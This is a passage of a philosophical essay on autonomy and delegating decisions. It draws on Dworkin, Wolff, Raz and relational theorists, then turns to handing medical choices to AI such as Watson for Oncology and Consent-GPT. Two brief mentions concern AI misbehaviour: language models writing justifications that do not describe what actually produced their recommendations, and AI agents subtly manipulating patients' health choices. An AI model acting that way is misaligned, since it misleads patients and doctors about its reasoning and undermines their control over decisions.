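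Vice argues that some people meet both of Dworkin's conditions and are still not autonomous. Critics often give the example of a wife who grew up believing that she should defer to her husband and who, on reflection, agrees. Walsh, in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, tries to deal with such cases without ruling out any particular way of life. She applies procedural conditions to a person's past, present and future. For the monk, this would mean asking how he came to value obedience, whether he endorses it today and whether he will be able to reconsider it. This seems a clear improvement because the slave's past and present may meet the conditions, but he has signed away much of his power to act on any later change of mind.

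### A present choice and a whole life

Mill and Dworkin differ partly over which moment in a person's life should count. Davies and Parker, defending their proposal that patients be able to appoint a doctor to decide for them, distinguish two ways of valuing autonomy. One can value it at a particular time, as an expression of what the person values now. Others should then respect her autonomous decision to give up autonomy in future. Alternatively, one can value autonomy over a whole life and try to protect or even maximise it. Others then need not respect even an autonomous decision if it severely threatens her future autonomy. Their examples are signing oneself into indentured servitude and having a medically unnecessary lobotomy that destroys important reasoning abilities.

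Both views permit the hernia patient to delegate, since he will be just as able to make decisions next week. They differ over lasting transfers. If only the present choice matters, others should respect the slave's decision to sell himself when he makes it, but they should also let him leave if he wants to ten years later. Respecting his current values gives them no reason to favour the values he had when he signed the contract. Holding him to it would require another principle, such as that people must keep their promises. Respect for present choice therefore permits very broad delegation but gives little support to delegation that a person can't end. The lobotomy is an exception, because it may leave nobody capable of wanting it reversed.

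Protecting autonomy over a lifetime avoids both results, but trying to maximise it can justify too much interference, because people may be overruled for the sake of their own future choices. Forcing a transfusion on a Jehovah's Witness could give her decades of further decisions to make, yet it is a standard example of violating autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on informed consent describes a subtler case, the philosopher David Velleman's suggestion that removing the option of voluntary euthanasia could increase patients' autonomy by freeing them from family pressure to choose it. It seems better to use the lifetime view to protect a minimum, which is that a person stays able to decide and can get out of arrangements she no longer wants.

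On the lifetime view, the monk has little autonomy if it is measured by the number of decisions he makes. But if autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values, forty years of obedience that he continues to endorse could be more autonomous than forty years of drifting between jobs. His position would become difficult if he lost his faith, because he would need a legal way to leave and the ability to find work and run a household after decades in which others had arranged his days.

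### Wolff on doing as one is told

Even the hernia patient fails the standard for autonomy that Robert Paul Wolff sets in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy* (1970). Wolff defines authority as the right to command and to have others obey. To obey is to do what someone says because he says it. Autonomous people can't do this, because they have to take responsibility for their actions, which involves gaining knowledge, examining their motives, predicting outcomes and criticising principles. They may listen to advice if they judge for themselves whether it is good. Wolff compares this to how a mathematician learns from colleagues, by following their proofs, and contrasts it with how people learn from an explorer, by accepting his reports of places they can't see.

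An autonomous person may still do what someone in charge says. On a sinking ship, Wolff would follow the captain's orders about the lifeboats if everyone else was doing so, because confusion would be dangerous. He would do the same if the others had come to obey a passenger's orders, so his reason would be the danger and not the captain's right to command.

Wolff uses a case much like that of the hernia patient. When he puts himself in his doctor's hands, he commits himself to whatever treatment the doctor prescribes, and he thinks this forfeits his autonomy, but only about his health. A person can also forfeit autonomy for a fixed period or for life, or submit to every command except an order to kill. The monk therefore gives up far more than the patient, and the slave gives up the most. Wolff has no doubt that people can forfeit their autonomy voluntarily, and he rejects the idea, which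 some might read into Rousseau, that nobody can willingly enter servitude. In his view, a person's willingness to hand over a decision does not show that she has kept her autonomy.

Wolff's conclusion about patients is milder than this suggests. He thinks it obvious that giving up autonomy is sometimes reasonable, and even wonders whether, "in a complex world of technical expertise", it is ever reasonable not to. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that autonomy is a person's primary obligation, unless other considerations can outweigh that obligation. But it means his position does not support a doctor who refuses to choose the technique when a patient asks her to.

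Wolff also insists that people who give up their autonomy remain responsible for what they do. If the abbot ordered the monk to beat a novice, the monk could not excuse himself by pointing to his vow. This part of the argument is persuasive, even though Wolff's standard of autonomy seems too high. Most people learn nearly everything they know about medicine, engineering or distant countries by taking someone's word for it, as they would an explorer's. To follow the surgeon's reasoning as a mathematician follows a proof, the patient would need years of surgical training.

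### Raz and where good advice stops

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that Wolff's kind of anarchist makes a mistake in assuming that autonomous people must decide every issue on its merits. According to Raz, one wise use of autonomy is to recognise the matters in which one would do best to follow someone else. He called his theory the service conception, because an authority is legitimate only if it serves the people under it, and he restated it in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, identifies three conditions:

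- **Normal justification:** the person would conform better to the reasons that apply to her anyway, regardless of the command, if she intends to be guided by the authority's commands than if she does not.
- **Independence:** on the matter in question, it is better for her to conform to those reasons than to decide for herself without authority.
- **Dependence:** the authority must base its commands on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to her.

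Raz regards reasons as facts, which can hold whether or not the person believes in them. A person conforms to a reason by acting consistently with it, even without understanding it. The hernia patient has reasons to want a lasting repair with little pain and few complications. A surgeon who has done hundreds of these operations is more likely to choose the technique that achieves this, and the patient loses little by not choosing the incision himself. The surgeon would fail the dependence condition by choosing keyhole surgery because he needed the practice.

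A patient who defers to a surgeon sets aside his own guesses about incisions instead of weighing them against the surgeon's choice. Raz calls a reason not to act on certain other reasons "exclusionary", and Moore's *Requiem for a Concept* lists deference to experts and the making of vows among the many things Raz used this idea to explain. Raz's theory of authority fits medicine imperfectly, because it concerns commands that people have a duty to obey, and a surgeon has no right to command a patient, who can refuse even good advice. But the theory still helps explain when deferring is a sensible use of one's own judgement.

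Raz replies to Wolff that people use their own judgement to recognise an authority, as they do when they decide to keep a promise or use a technical device, so their "ultimate self-reliance is preserved". Gur (2024) compares the two positions in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*. Raz's reply works for the choice of whom to trust, which the patient made himself. But the patient has still given up his own judgement about the operation, which is what Wolff means by forfeiting autonomy. Raz and Wolff disagree about which of these judgements a person has to keep.

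Another objection is that accepting authority subjects one's will to someone else's, which is more than not deciding for oneself. Owens raises this worry in *What Is the Problem with Authority* and notes that Raz came to acknowledge it. A patient who tossed a coin to choose between two techniques would not be deciding for himself, but he would not be under anyone's control either. Subjection to a surgeon's will for an hour is easy to accept, but for a slave, living under another person's will may be the worst part of his situation, even if his master gives few orders.

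The independence condition limits Raz's argument. He thinks people partly create their own moral world, because their projects, commitments and relationships help to determine what is valuable for them. In some matters, deciding for oneself therefore matters more than deciding well. Choosing a spouse is a plausible example, since even a matchmaker with a perfect record would have no authority to choose one for somebody. The choice between a bag and a replacement bladder is closer to this kind of decision than the choice between two incisions, because it affects how the patient will live. A patient may still ask his doctor to make that choice, but her better medical judgement does not give her the authority to make it.

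Raz gives the slave's agreement very little weight. As Kirby explains, consent can be decisive only when an authority almost meets the other conditions. An ordinary slave owner does not come close, because he gives orders for his own benefit. A wise and kind master is a harder case, and critics have complained that the service conception justifies too much. *The Limits of Razian Authority* (2012) replies to one version of this complaint that Raz does set substantive limits on authority, if "reluctantly and equivocally". The independence condition is one such limit. A kind master who chose his slave's religion and friends would exceed it, even if he chose well, but he might meet the conditions for telling the slave what to eat. Strangely, none of the three conditions directly rules out his authority on the ground that the slave can never leave.

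Raz wrote in 2006 that people must also be able to know that an authority is legitimate, which seems to require reliable beliefs about whether it meets the conditions. Kirby finds that other parts of Raz's work imply the opposite, and argues that Raz needs this requirement to claim that people who obey an authority remain self-reliant. Under it, the monk would have to keep judging whether the abbot deserves his obedience. If his vow forbade him even to ask, he would have lost the self-reliance that Raz uses to answer Wolff.

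Raz's view of the monk depends on which decisions the abbot makes. The monk may do better by letting the abbot assign kitchen work, but the decision to enter the monastery was the monk's to make, and perhaps the decision to visit his dying father is too. Raz's view also depends on whether a religious life is worthwhile. If it isn't, the monk may have no good reasons that the abbot's decisions could help him follow. Dworkin avoids this question because his view depends only on whether the monk endorses his life after reflection and came to do so without improper influence.

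### Standing

Scanlon worries that people who decline to choose lose standing. Davies and Parker reply with the example of a diner who asks a friend to order for her. Another of Scanlon's ideas, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on informed consent, strengthens their reply. In many areas of life, what matters is whether a person had the opportunity to choose well, whatever use she made of it. The diner had that opportunity because she was given a menu, even though she handed it over. A waiter who gave menus to everyone else at the table but not to her would be treating her as inferior, even if she would have handed hers over anyway.

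People can also have respectable reasons for declining a choice. The same entry credits Dworkin with observing that making one's own decisions can involve tortuous deliberation, accountability for embarrassing mistakes and social pressure to choose a certain way. We need not think less of the hernia patient for avoiding these. The slave, by contrast, loses the opportunity to choose. Low standing is part of slavery, and having once agreed to be a slave doesn't restore his standing.

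The reply is less convincing when one group declines far more often than others. If older or less educated patients usually leave decisions to their doctors, as the surveys suggest, busy doctors may stop offering them the choice. Later patients might then never get to choose, even though each earlier patient deferred freely. To prevent this, doctors would have to keep offering the choice to patients they expect to decline it.

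### Relying on others to govern oneself

Mill, Wolff and Raz all start from a person who could decide alone and ask how much of her decision-making she may hand over. Feminist philosophers developed relational accounts of autonomy because they thought this starting point was unrealistic. In *Scaffolding informed consent*, Wilkinson and Levy (2024) call the target of this criticism the "Marlboro Man", a solitary figure who needs nobody. Causal versions of the relational account hold that people need others to become autonomous, since somebody has to raise and teach them. Constitutive versions hold that relations with others are part of being autonomous, since even a hermit thinks with concepts he learned from other people and carries on an implicit dialogue with them.

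Relational theorists disagree about whether the monk and the slave are autonomous. Some accept any value that a person endorses on reflection, so both men could be autonomous. Others hold that autonomous people must have certain values. On a mixed view, some values are so self-effacing that a person who holds them can't properly endorse anything. Its proponents could deny that a contented slave is autonomous, and would ask whether the monk's humility leaves him any sense that his own judgement matters.

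Wilkinson and Levy go further with what they call scaffolded autonomy, in which other people do part of the thinking behind a decision. By contrast, a woman who asks friends about a treatment and then weighs their advice alone has social support but does all the thinking herself. Wilkinson and Levy borrow an example from research on ship navigation, where the knowledge needed to dock a large vessel is divided among the crew and their instruments. Couples do something similar when one partner remembers the birthdays and the other the bills, and they remind each other.

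Wilkinson and Levy think this applies to values as well as facts. Someone may be sincerely committed to equality but have only a vague idea of what it requires in a difficult case. She works this out partly by talking to people she trusts and watching what they do. So if a hospital shields a patient from her family and friends to make sure her decision is her own, it may prevent her from expressing her own values. In their imagined consultation, a doctor asks a woman with breast cancer whom she has talked to about big decisions in the past. The doctor mentions that some patients want only the facts, some want a recommendation and some want the doctor to decide. The woman may choose any of these, including deferring completely on this decision.

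They don't think people can defer about everything. If everyone did, nobody would make values precise. A person's values as a whole also remain her own, because "outsourcing does not go all the way down". And the people she relies on must respect her enough to listen to her. A monk who can discuss with his abbot what obedience requires might meet this standard, but the slave would not, because his master has no need to listen to him.

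In practice, it is hard to tell scaffolding from pressure. A common test is whether the patient would have made the same decision without the other person's influence. Wilkinson and Levy reject this test because good guidance also changes decisions. They prefer to ask what kind of influence it is and what it means in the patient's life, but they concede that doctors rarely know their patients well enough to answer. The same parents might help one woman to think and overwhelm another. Although Wilkinson and Levy reject the model of a solitary decision-maker, their safeguard still leaves the patient in ultimate control, including over whether to consult anyone at all.

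### Five conditions for delegating

These philosophers disagree about what autonomy is, but several of them would agree that a transfer preserves it if the person understands the transfer, makes it voluntarily, limits its scope, can revoke it and remains able to decide for herself. None of these five conditions is supported by all of the philosophers.

They come closest to agreeing on *understanding*, but they disagree about what a person has to understand. On the reading of Raz that preserves self-reliance, she needs good grounds for trusting the authority. Wilkinson and Levy allow her to rely on other people for part of her understanding. Wolff considers both insufficient because he thinks an autonomous person has to judge the advice itself. The parts of Raz's work that Kirby finds inconsistent with self-reliance would remove this requirement, because they would allow an authority to be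 legitimate over people who don't recognise its legitimacy.

Mill and Dworkin both require the transfer of a decision to be voluntary. Mill treats a voluntary choice as evidence of what is good for the person, and Dworkin excludes influences that make a person's reflection alien to her. Raz rejects voluntariness as a general condition, because an authority can serve people well without their consent. Wolff denies that people preserve their autonomy when they hand over decisions, even when they do so voluntarily.

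They disagree more sharply about whether the delegation must have a *limited scope*. Mill would not enforce a surrender of all liberty, Raz excludes matters that people should decide for themselves, and Wilkinson and Levy rule out total deference. Davies and Parker confine their appointed doctor to a particular medical decision. Dworkin is the main dissenter, because his conditions allow complete obedience if the person endorses it. Wolff agrees that a narrow transfer gives up less autonomy, but he counts even letting someone else choose a surgical technique as a loss.

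Mill makes the strongest case for *revocability*, although he exempts engagements about money. Davies and Parker include it in their model. Dworkin's two conditions don't require it, but Walsh's attention to a person's future gives a procedural theorist some reason to add it. Someone who respects only present choices can let a person promise never to change her mind, but will have trouble explaining why anyone should hold her to that promise.

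The last condition, *preserved ability*, follows most directly from protecting autonomy over a lifetime, which is why Davies and Parker emphasise that their patients lose none of their capacity. A defender of present choice would reject this condition, and would have to respect an autonomous request for the lobotomy. Dworkin has some reason to accept it, because a person who can no longer reflect can no longer endorse the life she leads. The condition also affects how much revocability is worth, because a monk who is free to leave after forty years may be unable to manage without instructions. Whether long delegation weakens people's abilities in this way is an empirical question.

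## What changes when the delegate is a machine?

Philosophers worked out these conditions with human delegates in mind, such as surgeons, abbots and masters. Suppose the man with bladder cancer still can't face choosing between a bag and a replacement bladder. He could give the decision to his doctor, to his son, who would look after him at home, or to an AI system that has processed his medical records and more research on bladder surgery than any doctor could read. The three differ in what they owe him, who answers for their mistakes, what reasons they can give, how well they know his values, and whose interests shaped them.

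Some of these differences are inherent to machines, but others result only from how companies currently build AI systems and how the law treats them. Engineers and legislators could remove the second kind.

### Loyalty and outside interests

The doctor has a professional duty to act in her patient's interests, and under Davies and Parker's proposal she would also owe him a fiduciary's loyalty. The son's loyalty rests on affection and family ties. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be loyal. In *Medical AI*, Mainz discusses Hatherley's influential argument that medical AI can be reliable but not trustworthy. In Hatherley's view, a patient's trust gives the clinician a moral obligation to do what he has entrusted to her. Software presumably can't take on an obligation. Mainz replies that at least one philosophical account of trust would allow medical AI to be trustworthy,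 and that people mostly care whether it is reliable anyway. He also disputes that trust creates obligations in the way Hatherley describes.

Reliability may be all that matters when an AI system measures a tumour on a scan, because everyone agrees on what a good measurement is. It is less adequate when someone chooses for another person. A delegate can only be reliable at a particular task, and part of the doctor's job is to notice when the task has changed. If the man mentions on the morning of the operation that he swims every day, a loyal doctor will reconsider the bag, even if no one told her to ask about swimming.

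No current AI system owes the man anything, and as long as machines cannot have duties, this is a difference in principle between them and human delegates. How much it matters in practice depends on the law. Legislators could impose a duty of loyalty on the hospital or company that runs the system, as they do on trustees, so that he would at least know who owed him that duty.

Human delegates also have interests of their own. A surgeon may favour the operation she needs to practise, and a son may favour whichever one makes less work at home. With an AI system, the interests are those of the people who built and sold it, and a patient is less likely to know about them. Much of the debate concerns IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system of the 2010s that ranked treatments for individual cancer patients. *Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020) uses it as a case study. IBM's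 engineers built Watson with oncologists from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, so a patient elsewhere whose doctor consulted it was relying partly on one hospital's judgement. In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci considers the commercial problems more serious than the ethical ones. He fears that health services could be privatised indirectly as they come to depend on such technology.

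This difference comes from ownership and design. A public health service could commission its own system and publish what the system was built to achieve. It would still have to be careful, because a preference built into a popular system affects everyone whose doctor uses it, not just one surgeon's patients.

### Responsibility for mistakes

If the doctor chooses negligently, the man can complain to her regulator or sue. He has less recourse against his son, who has no legal authority to make the choice while his father has capacity. If an AI system makes the mistake, it is unclear whom to hold responsible. *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Gundersen and Bærøe, 2022) lists four candidates: the doctor who relied on the system, the hospital that adopted it, the computer scientists who designed it, and the algorithm itself.

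British practitioners were no clearer about liability. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* (Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reports on workshops with 31 people, including software developers, pathologists, lawyers and patients' representatives. They discussed a test for early signs of oesophageal cancer, in which the patient swallows a sponge on a string and an AI system helps to analyse the cells it collects. All the groups were concerned about the uncertainty over liability. The pathologists pointed out that they often disagree about a slide. They call this a discrepancy, meaning a difference of professional opinion, and reserve "error" for work below the expected standard. They assumed that only errors would lead to liability, but the courts might not make the same distinction.

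Mistakes are harder to trace when several AI agents work together. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 articles. One agent's mistake can pass through the others until nobody can attribute the harm to a single component. The paper also cites research on mixed teams in which people tended to take responsibility for failures, while the system got the credit for successes. A doctor could therefore have to answer for a decision she neither made nor could check.

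Most of this difference is a matter of current law, since legislators could settle who pays. But some patients want an apology from whoever made the decision, or want to see that person disciplined, and legislation can't make software give them either.

### What a person needs to know before deferring

Floridi and colleagues require that people know how the AI would act before choosing who decides. This requirement comes from their fifth principle, explicability. Without that knowledge, a person has no basis for comparing the system's decision with the one she would make herself. Raz similarly requires that people be able to know whether an authority is legitimate.

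Knowing "how the AI would act" could mean several things. The man might know the system's record, which is how similar patients fared when they followed its recommendations. He might know its aim, such as maximising survival, or why it recommends this operation for him. A patient deferring to a surgeon usually has some idea of all three, although he knows nothing about how her brain produces her opinions.

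Knowing what a system is trained to maximise is not enough to tell whether its recommendation fits a patient's values. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* gives the example of Alice, who prefers a longer life to a comfortable one, but only because she hopes to see her granddaughter born. Her adviser, Bob, thinks chemotherapy suits her values. He has a system trained to maximise years of life, whose reasoning nobody can inspect. That aim seems to match Alice's preference, but the system might estimate that chemotherapy won't keep her alive until the birth and recommend palliative care instead. Bob cannot tell whether to follow the recommendation. The system is useless if he ignores it, but he still risks acting paternalistically if he follows it whenever its aim matches what his patient wants. Even when the recommendation fits Alice's values, she cannot find out that it does.

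A doctor's own duties also require reasons. Gundersen and Bærøe derive four duties from the ideal of shared decision-making. Doctors must understand the patient's condition, rely on evidence they have grounds to trust, assess the benefits and risks, and explain all this so that the patient can deliberate with them. A doctor who can't explain an AI system's output has difficulty with each duty. She can't tell whether the output reflects what is unusual about her patient, and she can tell the patient little beyond the conclusion. According to Gundersen and Bærøe, asking the patient to accept it anyway is another form of paternalism.

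Doctors already rely on test results they couldn't derive themselves. What Gundersen and Bærøe call the ordinary evidence model treats an AI system's output as more evidence of this kind. They reject the model partly because doctors have no control over how designers choose data and build the algorithm. The model seems reasonable for an estimate, such as the probability that a sample contains cancer cells, but much less reasonable for a recommended treatment, because a recommendation already includes a judgement about which outcomes matter.

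*Owning Decisions* makes a related distinction between disagreement over facts and disagreement over values. An AI system may get the facts right but weigh them by values its user doesn't share. Current explanation tools often fail to reveal this. A heat map, for instance, shows a doctor which part of an image most influenced the output, but not whether it was reasonable to rely on that part. A language model can write a fluent justification that doesn't describe what actually produced its recommendation. Xie and colleagues warn of "compound opacity" in systems with several agents, where people can partly interpret each agent but can't reconstruct how the agents' interactions led to the result. One proposed remedy is to have the agents exchange messages in ordinary language and keep a record for auditors.

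Human delegates don't always give good reasons either. The son may only be able to say that his father would hate the bag. But his father can ask why he thinks so and correct him if he is wrong. An AI system could in principle support a conversation like that, provided its answers actually bear on the recommendation. The difference is therefore a matter of design, though much of it remains with present techniques.

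### Does ranking treatments impose a value?

In 2019 the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued that Watson threatened patient autonomy because it ranked treatments by survival, regardless of what the patient cared about. One person with a terminal illness may want more chemotherapy while another wants to be comfortable, but the ranking would be the same for both. McDougall thought patients' values should shape the ranking from the start, and that it was too late for a doctor to discuss them once the list was on the screen. She also feared that doctors and patients would treat the ranking as the right answer and overlook the value judgement in it. She called for value-flexible systems, which would rank treatments by each patient's priorities.

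If the two operations offered the man with bladder cancer similar survival, for example, a ranking by survival would place them about level or separate them by a small difference that mattered less to him than his job.

Di Nucci raised three objections. The first was that Watson used machine learning and wasn't really AI, a term he reserved for machines that imitate human creativity. Few people now use the term this way, and the dispute about values doesn't depend on its definition. The second was that McDougall had criticised one version of one product. Machine learning is good at handling large amounts of varied information, so Di Nucci thought it was particularly well suited to considering individual preferences, and certainly better suited than overworked oncologists.

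Di Nucci's third objection was that giving advice differs from making a decision. Watson supplied evidence, and the doctor and patient then decided. Respect for autonomy requires that patients take part in the decision, but not in preparing the advice. Doctors also pressure patients and frame their options, so he thought it unfair to worry about this only when a machine lists the options. He concluded that the real danger might be adding patients' values to the calculation, because the advice would no longer be purely medical and nobody could see how the values had affected it.

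McDougall replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019) that she had never made an apocalyptic argument. She thought systems like Watson create both risks and opportunities for shared decision-making.

Di Nucci is right that advising and deciding are different, and a patient doesn't delegate anything by reading a ranking. But while survival figures for each treatment would be evidence, ranking the treatments also requires someone to decide what makes one better than another. His conclusion is also in tension with his second objection, where he praises machine learning for being able to include the preferences he then suggests leaving out. His worry about opacity is more useful. A patient who sees only a personalised ranking can't tell whether a treatment came first because it works better or because the system got his preferences wrong.

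Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, tried to make the dispute more precise by using the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's distinction between decisional autonomy, which roughly concerns making a decision, and practical autonomy, which concerns being able to act on it. They argued that the way Watson presented its results might affect decisional autonomy, while the way it produced knowledge might affect practical autonomy. For example, a list that makes one treatment look like the obvious answer could distort a patient's decision, and a system that had learned nothing about a treatment could keep the patient from ever getting it.

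They also proposed an empirical test, borrowed from research on the leaflets and videos that help patients choose. Value-congruence measures how well a patient's treatment matches what the patient values. Researchers could compare it between patients whose doctors use a system like Watson and patients whose doctors don't. This would improve on arguing from first principles, but a paternalistic doctor who guessed well would also score highly. Like Alice, the patient might get the right treatment without knowing why it was right. Value-congruence therefore measures only part of whether the patient governed the decision.

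### Systems that can ask

Watson's fixed ranking came from its design, and language models make a different design much easier. A patient's son has known him for decades and his doctor perhaps for an hour, but a language model can ask him questions for as long as he is willing to answer. Allen, Rodríguez Hannikainen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, describe proposals for systems that would ask patients which risks matter to them. British law has required doctors to find this out since a court case in 2015. An AI system could ask the police officer with bladder cancer about his work before it compared the operations, which would answer much of McDougall's complaint.

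Di Nucci's worry then becomes more pressing, because the recommendation depends both on medical evidence and on the model's interpretation of what the patient told it. One solution would be for the system to present these separately, first describing what each operation does before showing how its ranking of the operations changes if the patient cares more about his job than about continence. He could correct the interpretation without having to dispute the evidence.

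The conversation itself can also introduce values. *Consent-GPT* (Allen, Earp and colleagues, 2023) includes a simulated exchange between a language model and Jane, a mother of three who is considering sterilisation. Jane is unsure about the operation but doesn't want to upset her partner. The model suggests that she talk to her partner and a counsellor, but it also tells her that the decision should be "primarily about you, not about anyone else". That is a contestable view of how couples should decide, and Wilkinson and Levy would want to know more about the relationship first. Still, a doctor might well say the same, and Jane may need to hear it if her partner is pressuring her. The exchange contains no ranking, so a patient looking out for built-in values could easily miss this one.

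Xie and colleagues found similar concerns in recent work on AI agents, including subtle manipulation of health choices and a tendency to follow general patterns without enough regard for a patient's culture and circumstances. Their sources recommend leaving value-laden decisions to people. *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making*, a 2026 review, describes this as still the normal arrangement, with physicians making the value judgements and authorising treatment while AI systems gather information and predict outcomes. Much of this work is conceptual, and eight of the 21 articles in Xie and colleagues' review were reviews. The work gives good reasons for caution, but it doesn't establish that a language model is worse than a busy doctor at finding out what a patient wants. Value-congruence would be a sensible way to compare the two.

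### Patients who have delegated nothing

Someone who describes her symptoms to a chatbot at home and follows its advice has willingly relied on AI. The patient who swallows the sponge may not know that an AI system will help analyse her cells. Her hospital chose to use the system. Like the prisoner whose parole board uses a scoring system, she has not delegated any decision, because she never had the power to decide how the laboratory reads its slides. As hospitals adopt more AI, there will be many patients like her.

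A doctor's use of AI can also change what a patient has agreed to. Suppose the man with bladder cancer appoints his doctor to choose for him, and she adopts the system's first recommendation. Under an old legal maxim, a delegate may not pass a task on without permission, and he authorized only her. She remains within her authority if she treats the recommendation as advice and still asks whether it suits him. In practice, it may be hard to tell whether she has done so. Xie and colleagues report a concern that clinicians will defer when several AI agents confidently agree, making human oversight a formality.

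Patients don't seem to feel that they are choosing to delegate decisions to AI. For *Exploring Patient Participation in AI-Supported Health Care* (2025), Arbelaez Ossa, Rost and colleagues interviewed 21 outpatients at a hospital in Basel and 21 professionals who work on medical AI. Interviewees described AI as an unavoidable and potentially harmful force in health care. Many patients thought they understood too little to take part in AI-supported care and had little influence over how AI developed. Some relied on their doctors to deal with it, while others saw it as something they could only accept or reject.

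The interviews took place between 2021 and 2023 and used imagined cases, so patients who now use chatbots regularly might feel more confident. The researchers also acknowledge that their commitment to empowering patients influenced their interpretation. Even so, a person who goes along with something because it seems inevitable is not willing in the sense that the AI4People argument requires.

### Letting AI take consent for surgery

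*Consent-GPT* proposes using AI in the consent procedure, which is meant to protect patients' authority. Consent to surgery usually has two stages. The surgeon and patient first discuss the options and the patient's values, and the patient decides in principle to have the operation. In a later conversation, somebody explains the details and risks, and the patient signs a form. British surgeons often leave this second conversation to a junior doctor, and Allen and colleagues consider whether a language model could handle it instead. Jane would talk to an app whenever she liked in the weeks before her operation. Her surgeon would receive the transcript, deal with anything the app couldn't, and confirm her consent on the day.

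Under this proposal, the surgeon delegates a conversation to the machine. Jane delegates nothing and still decides whether to have the operation. The surgeon remains responsible for making sure her consent is valid.

The main argument for the app is that the present system works badly. Allen and colleagues cite a study of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90% of whom had taken consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. In a study of Irish surgical interns, 73.3% had never been supervised while taking consent. Patients often have the conversation on the morning of surgery, when it is hard to back out. An app would give them more time and leave a full record. Allen and colleagues don't go as far as endorsing it, but they think it would probably be better than a junior doctor under the same conditions. If evidence confirmed this, they say, doctors might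 be obliged to use it.

One advantage of a junior doctor is that she can recognise when a question is beyond her and fetch someone senior. Allen and colleagues accept that a language model can't assess its own abilities in this way, or bear responsibility as she does. They also acknowledge that it may give false information, and that patients may click through its explanations as they do with other digital forms. In a small example from their own demonstration, pain after the operation was missing from the model's first list of risks and appeared only when Jane complained. A surgeon could spot the omission in the transcript, but if she has to read every transcript closely she may save little time.

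The 2025 survey tested how the British public would judge such consent. Its 376 participants read about Robin, a patient who needed gallbladder removal. The explanation of the operation was the same in every version, but it was attributed to the surgeon, a junior doctor or an app. In the app group, 87.6% agreed that Robin's consent was valid, compared with about 96% for the junior doctor and 98% for the surgeon.

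Participants liked the process much less than these figures suggest. In the app group, 35.5% disagreed that it was satisfactory. Allen and colleagues compare this with 2.3% for the junior doctor, but in their detailed results 2.3% is the share who *strongly* disagreed, and the equivalent share for the app is 17.4%. The gap is large on either measure, since about 93% were satisfied with the junior doctor and at most about 7% can have been dissatisfied.

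This result is more striking because the story favoured the app. Robin could use it for two weeks but had only ten minutes with either doctor on the morning of surgery. Participants apparently objected to the absence of a person. Some wrote that consent felt less meaningful without one, or that a doctor might have noticed Robin's body language. But they were imagining themselves as patients, and real patients who had used the app might feel differently.

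The 87.6% also needs caution because it combines answers about whether the consent was meaningful, sufficient and proper, and because Robin's surgeon had checked the paperwork. Allen and colleagues cite earlier research in which ordinary people judged consent mainly by whether the person could decide, and less by whether she was well informed. Participants may have considered the consent valid simply because Robin was a capable adult who signed the form. That would be a low standard for a system whose main purpose is to inform people.

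### Telling patients and letting them refuse

Participants in the British workshops did not agree on what patients should know about AI in their care. Pathologists and developers objected to treating AI as a special case, because laboratories don't currently tell patients how they process slides. Others thought too much information could do harm. Several favoured a short description of what the system does, with directions to further information for anyone interested.

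The argument for telling patients that AI was used is strongest when the AI affects what they are consenting to. A patient whose doctor recommends chemotherapy because a system ranked it first should know what the ranking measures, since her priorities may differ. Xie and colleagues report proposals that consent discussions cover how much the AI system does on its own, and that a clinician put its recommendations in context. By the same reasoning, she has less claim to know which software counted her cells, though the hospital could easily add a one-line notice.

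A right to refuse takes more resources, because someone has to do the work instead. The ethical and legal experts in the workshops pointed out that the National Health Service doesn't generally let patients choose how it analyses their samples. They thought offering that choice might even be unethical when resources are scarce, since a pathologist who rereads one patient's slides keeps others waiting. But participants also thought it might be wrong to leave people who distrust AI with no alternative. Data protection law may also give patients some rights over decisions made solely by machines. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues cite an earlier British study in which patients were comfortable with AI only if they had a choice about its use and could contest its decisions.

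These positions conflict less when the tasks are considered separately. A patient who refuses automated slide analysis asks for scarce expert time and may gain nothing from it, but one who refuses to discuss her operation with an app is asking for a conversation that hospitals already provide. The survey suggests that many people would value that conversation. In a separate survey of 550 British surgeons, which Allen and colleagues also cite, nearly half finished their consent discussions within ten minutes. A hospital could therefore keep offering these discussions, unless most of its patients chose them over the app.

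## Do people hand decisions to AI willingly, and which do they keep?

AI4People assumed that people who adopt AI give up decision-making power by choice. Researchers have since tested parts of this assumption in laboratory games, in surveys about AI agents, and in records of what people ask AI systems to do. The oldest evidence comes from the games, and it suggests that people are often reluctant to hand over a decision.

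### Paying to keep a decision

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) tested whether people value deciding for its own sake. Someone who cared only about results would keep the decisions she could make best and delegate the rest. In the experiment, one player could make a choice that affected both players' earnings or leave it to the other player. She stated the minimum effort the other player would have to make before she would delegate, and at that level she was indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it away. The experimenters then turned the likely results of keeping the decision and of delegating it into two lotteries, and asked her what each was worth to her when no decision came with it.

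A player who cared only about money should have valued the lottery that matched delegating and the one that matched keeping control equally. Most players valued the delegation lottery more highly, by about 17% on average, so they had been turning down better prospects to stay in charge.

*The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) reports an experiment in which people could delegate to a machine. Fifty people, recruited through a London university, first spent 120 rounds picking the better of two coloured shapes. In half the rounds a correct choice won £10, and in the other half it avoided losing £10. The experimenters told them to look for the rules, if any, that made some shapes better. There were none, so everyone was guessing and could expect to be right half the time.

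In a second set of rounds, participants could leave the choice to an "artificial advisor", which they knew was a computer algorithm. They saw how often it was right and its fee, which they paid only if it chose correctly. An advisor that was right 90% of the time but charged £5 would earn them less on average than guessing. The experimenters set the fees so that delegating was better in exactly half of the rounds.

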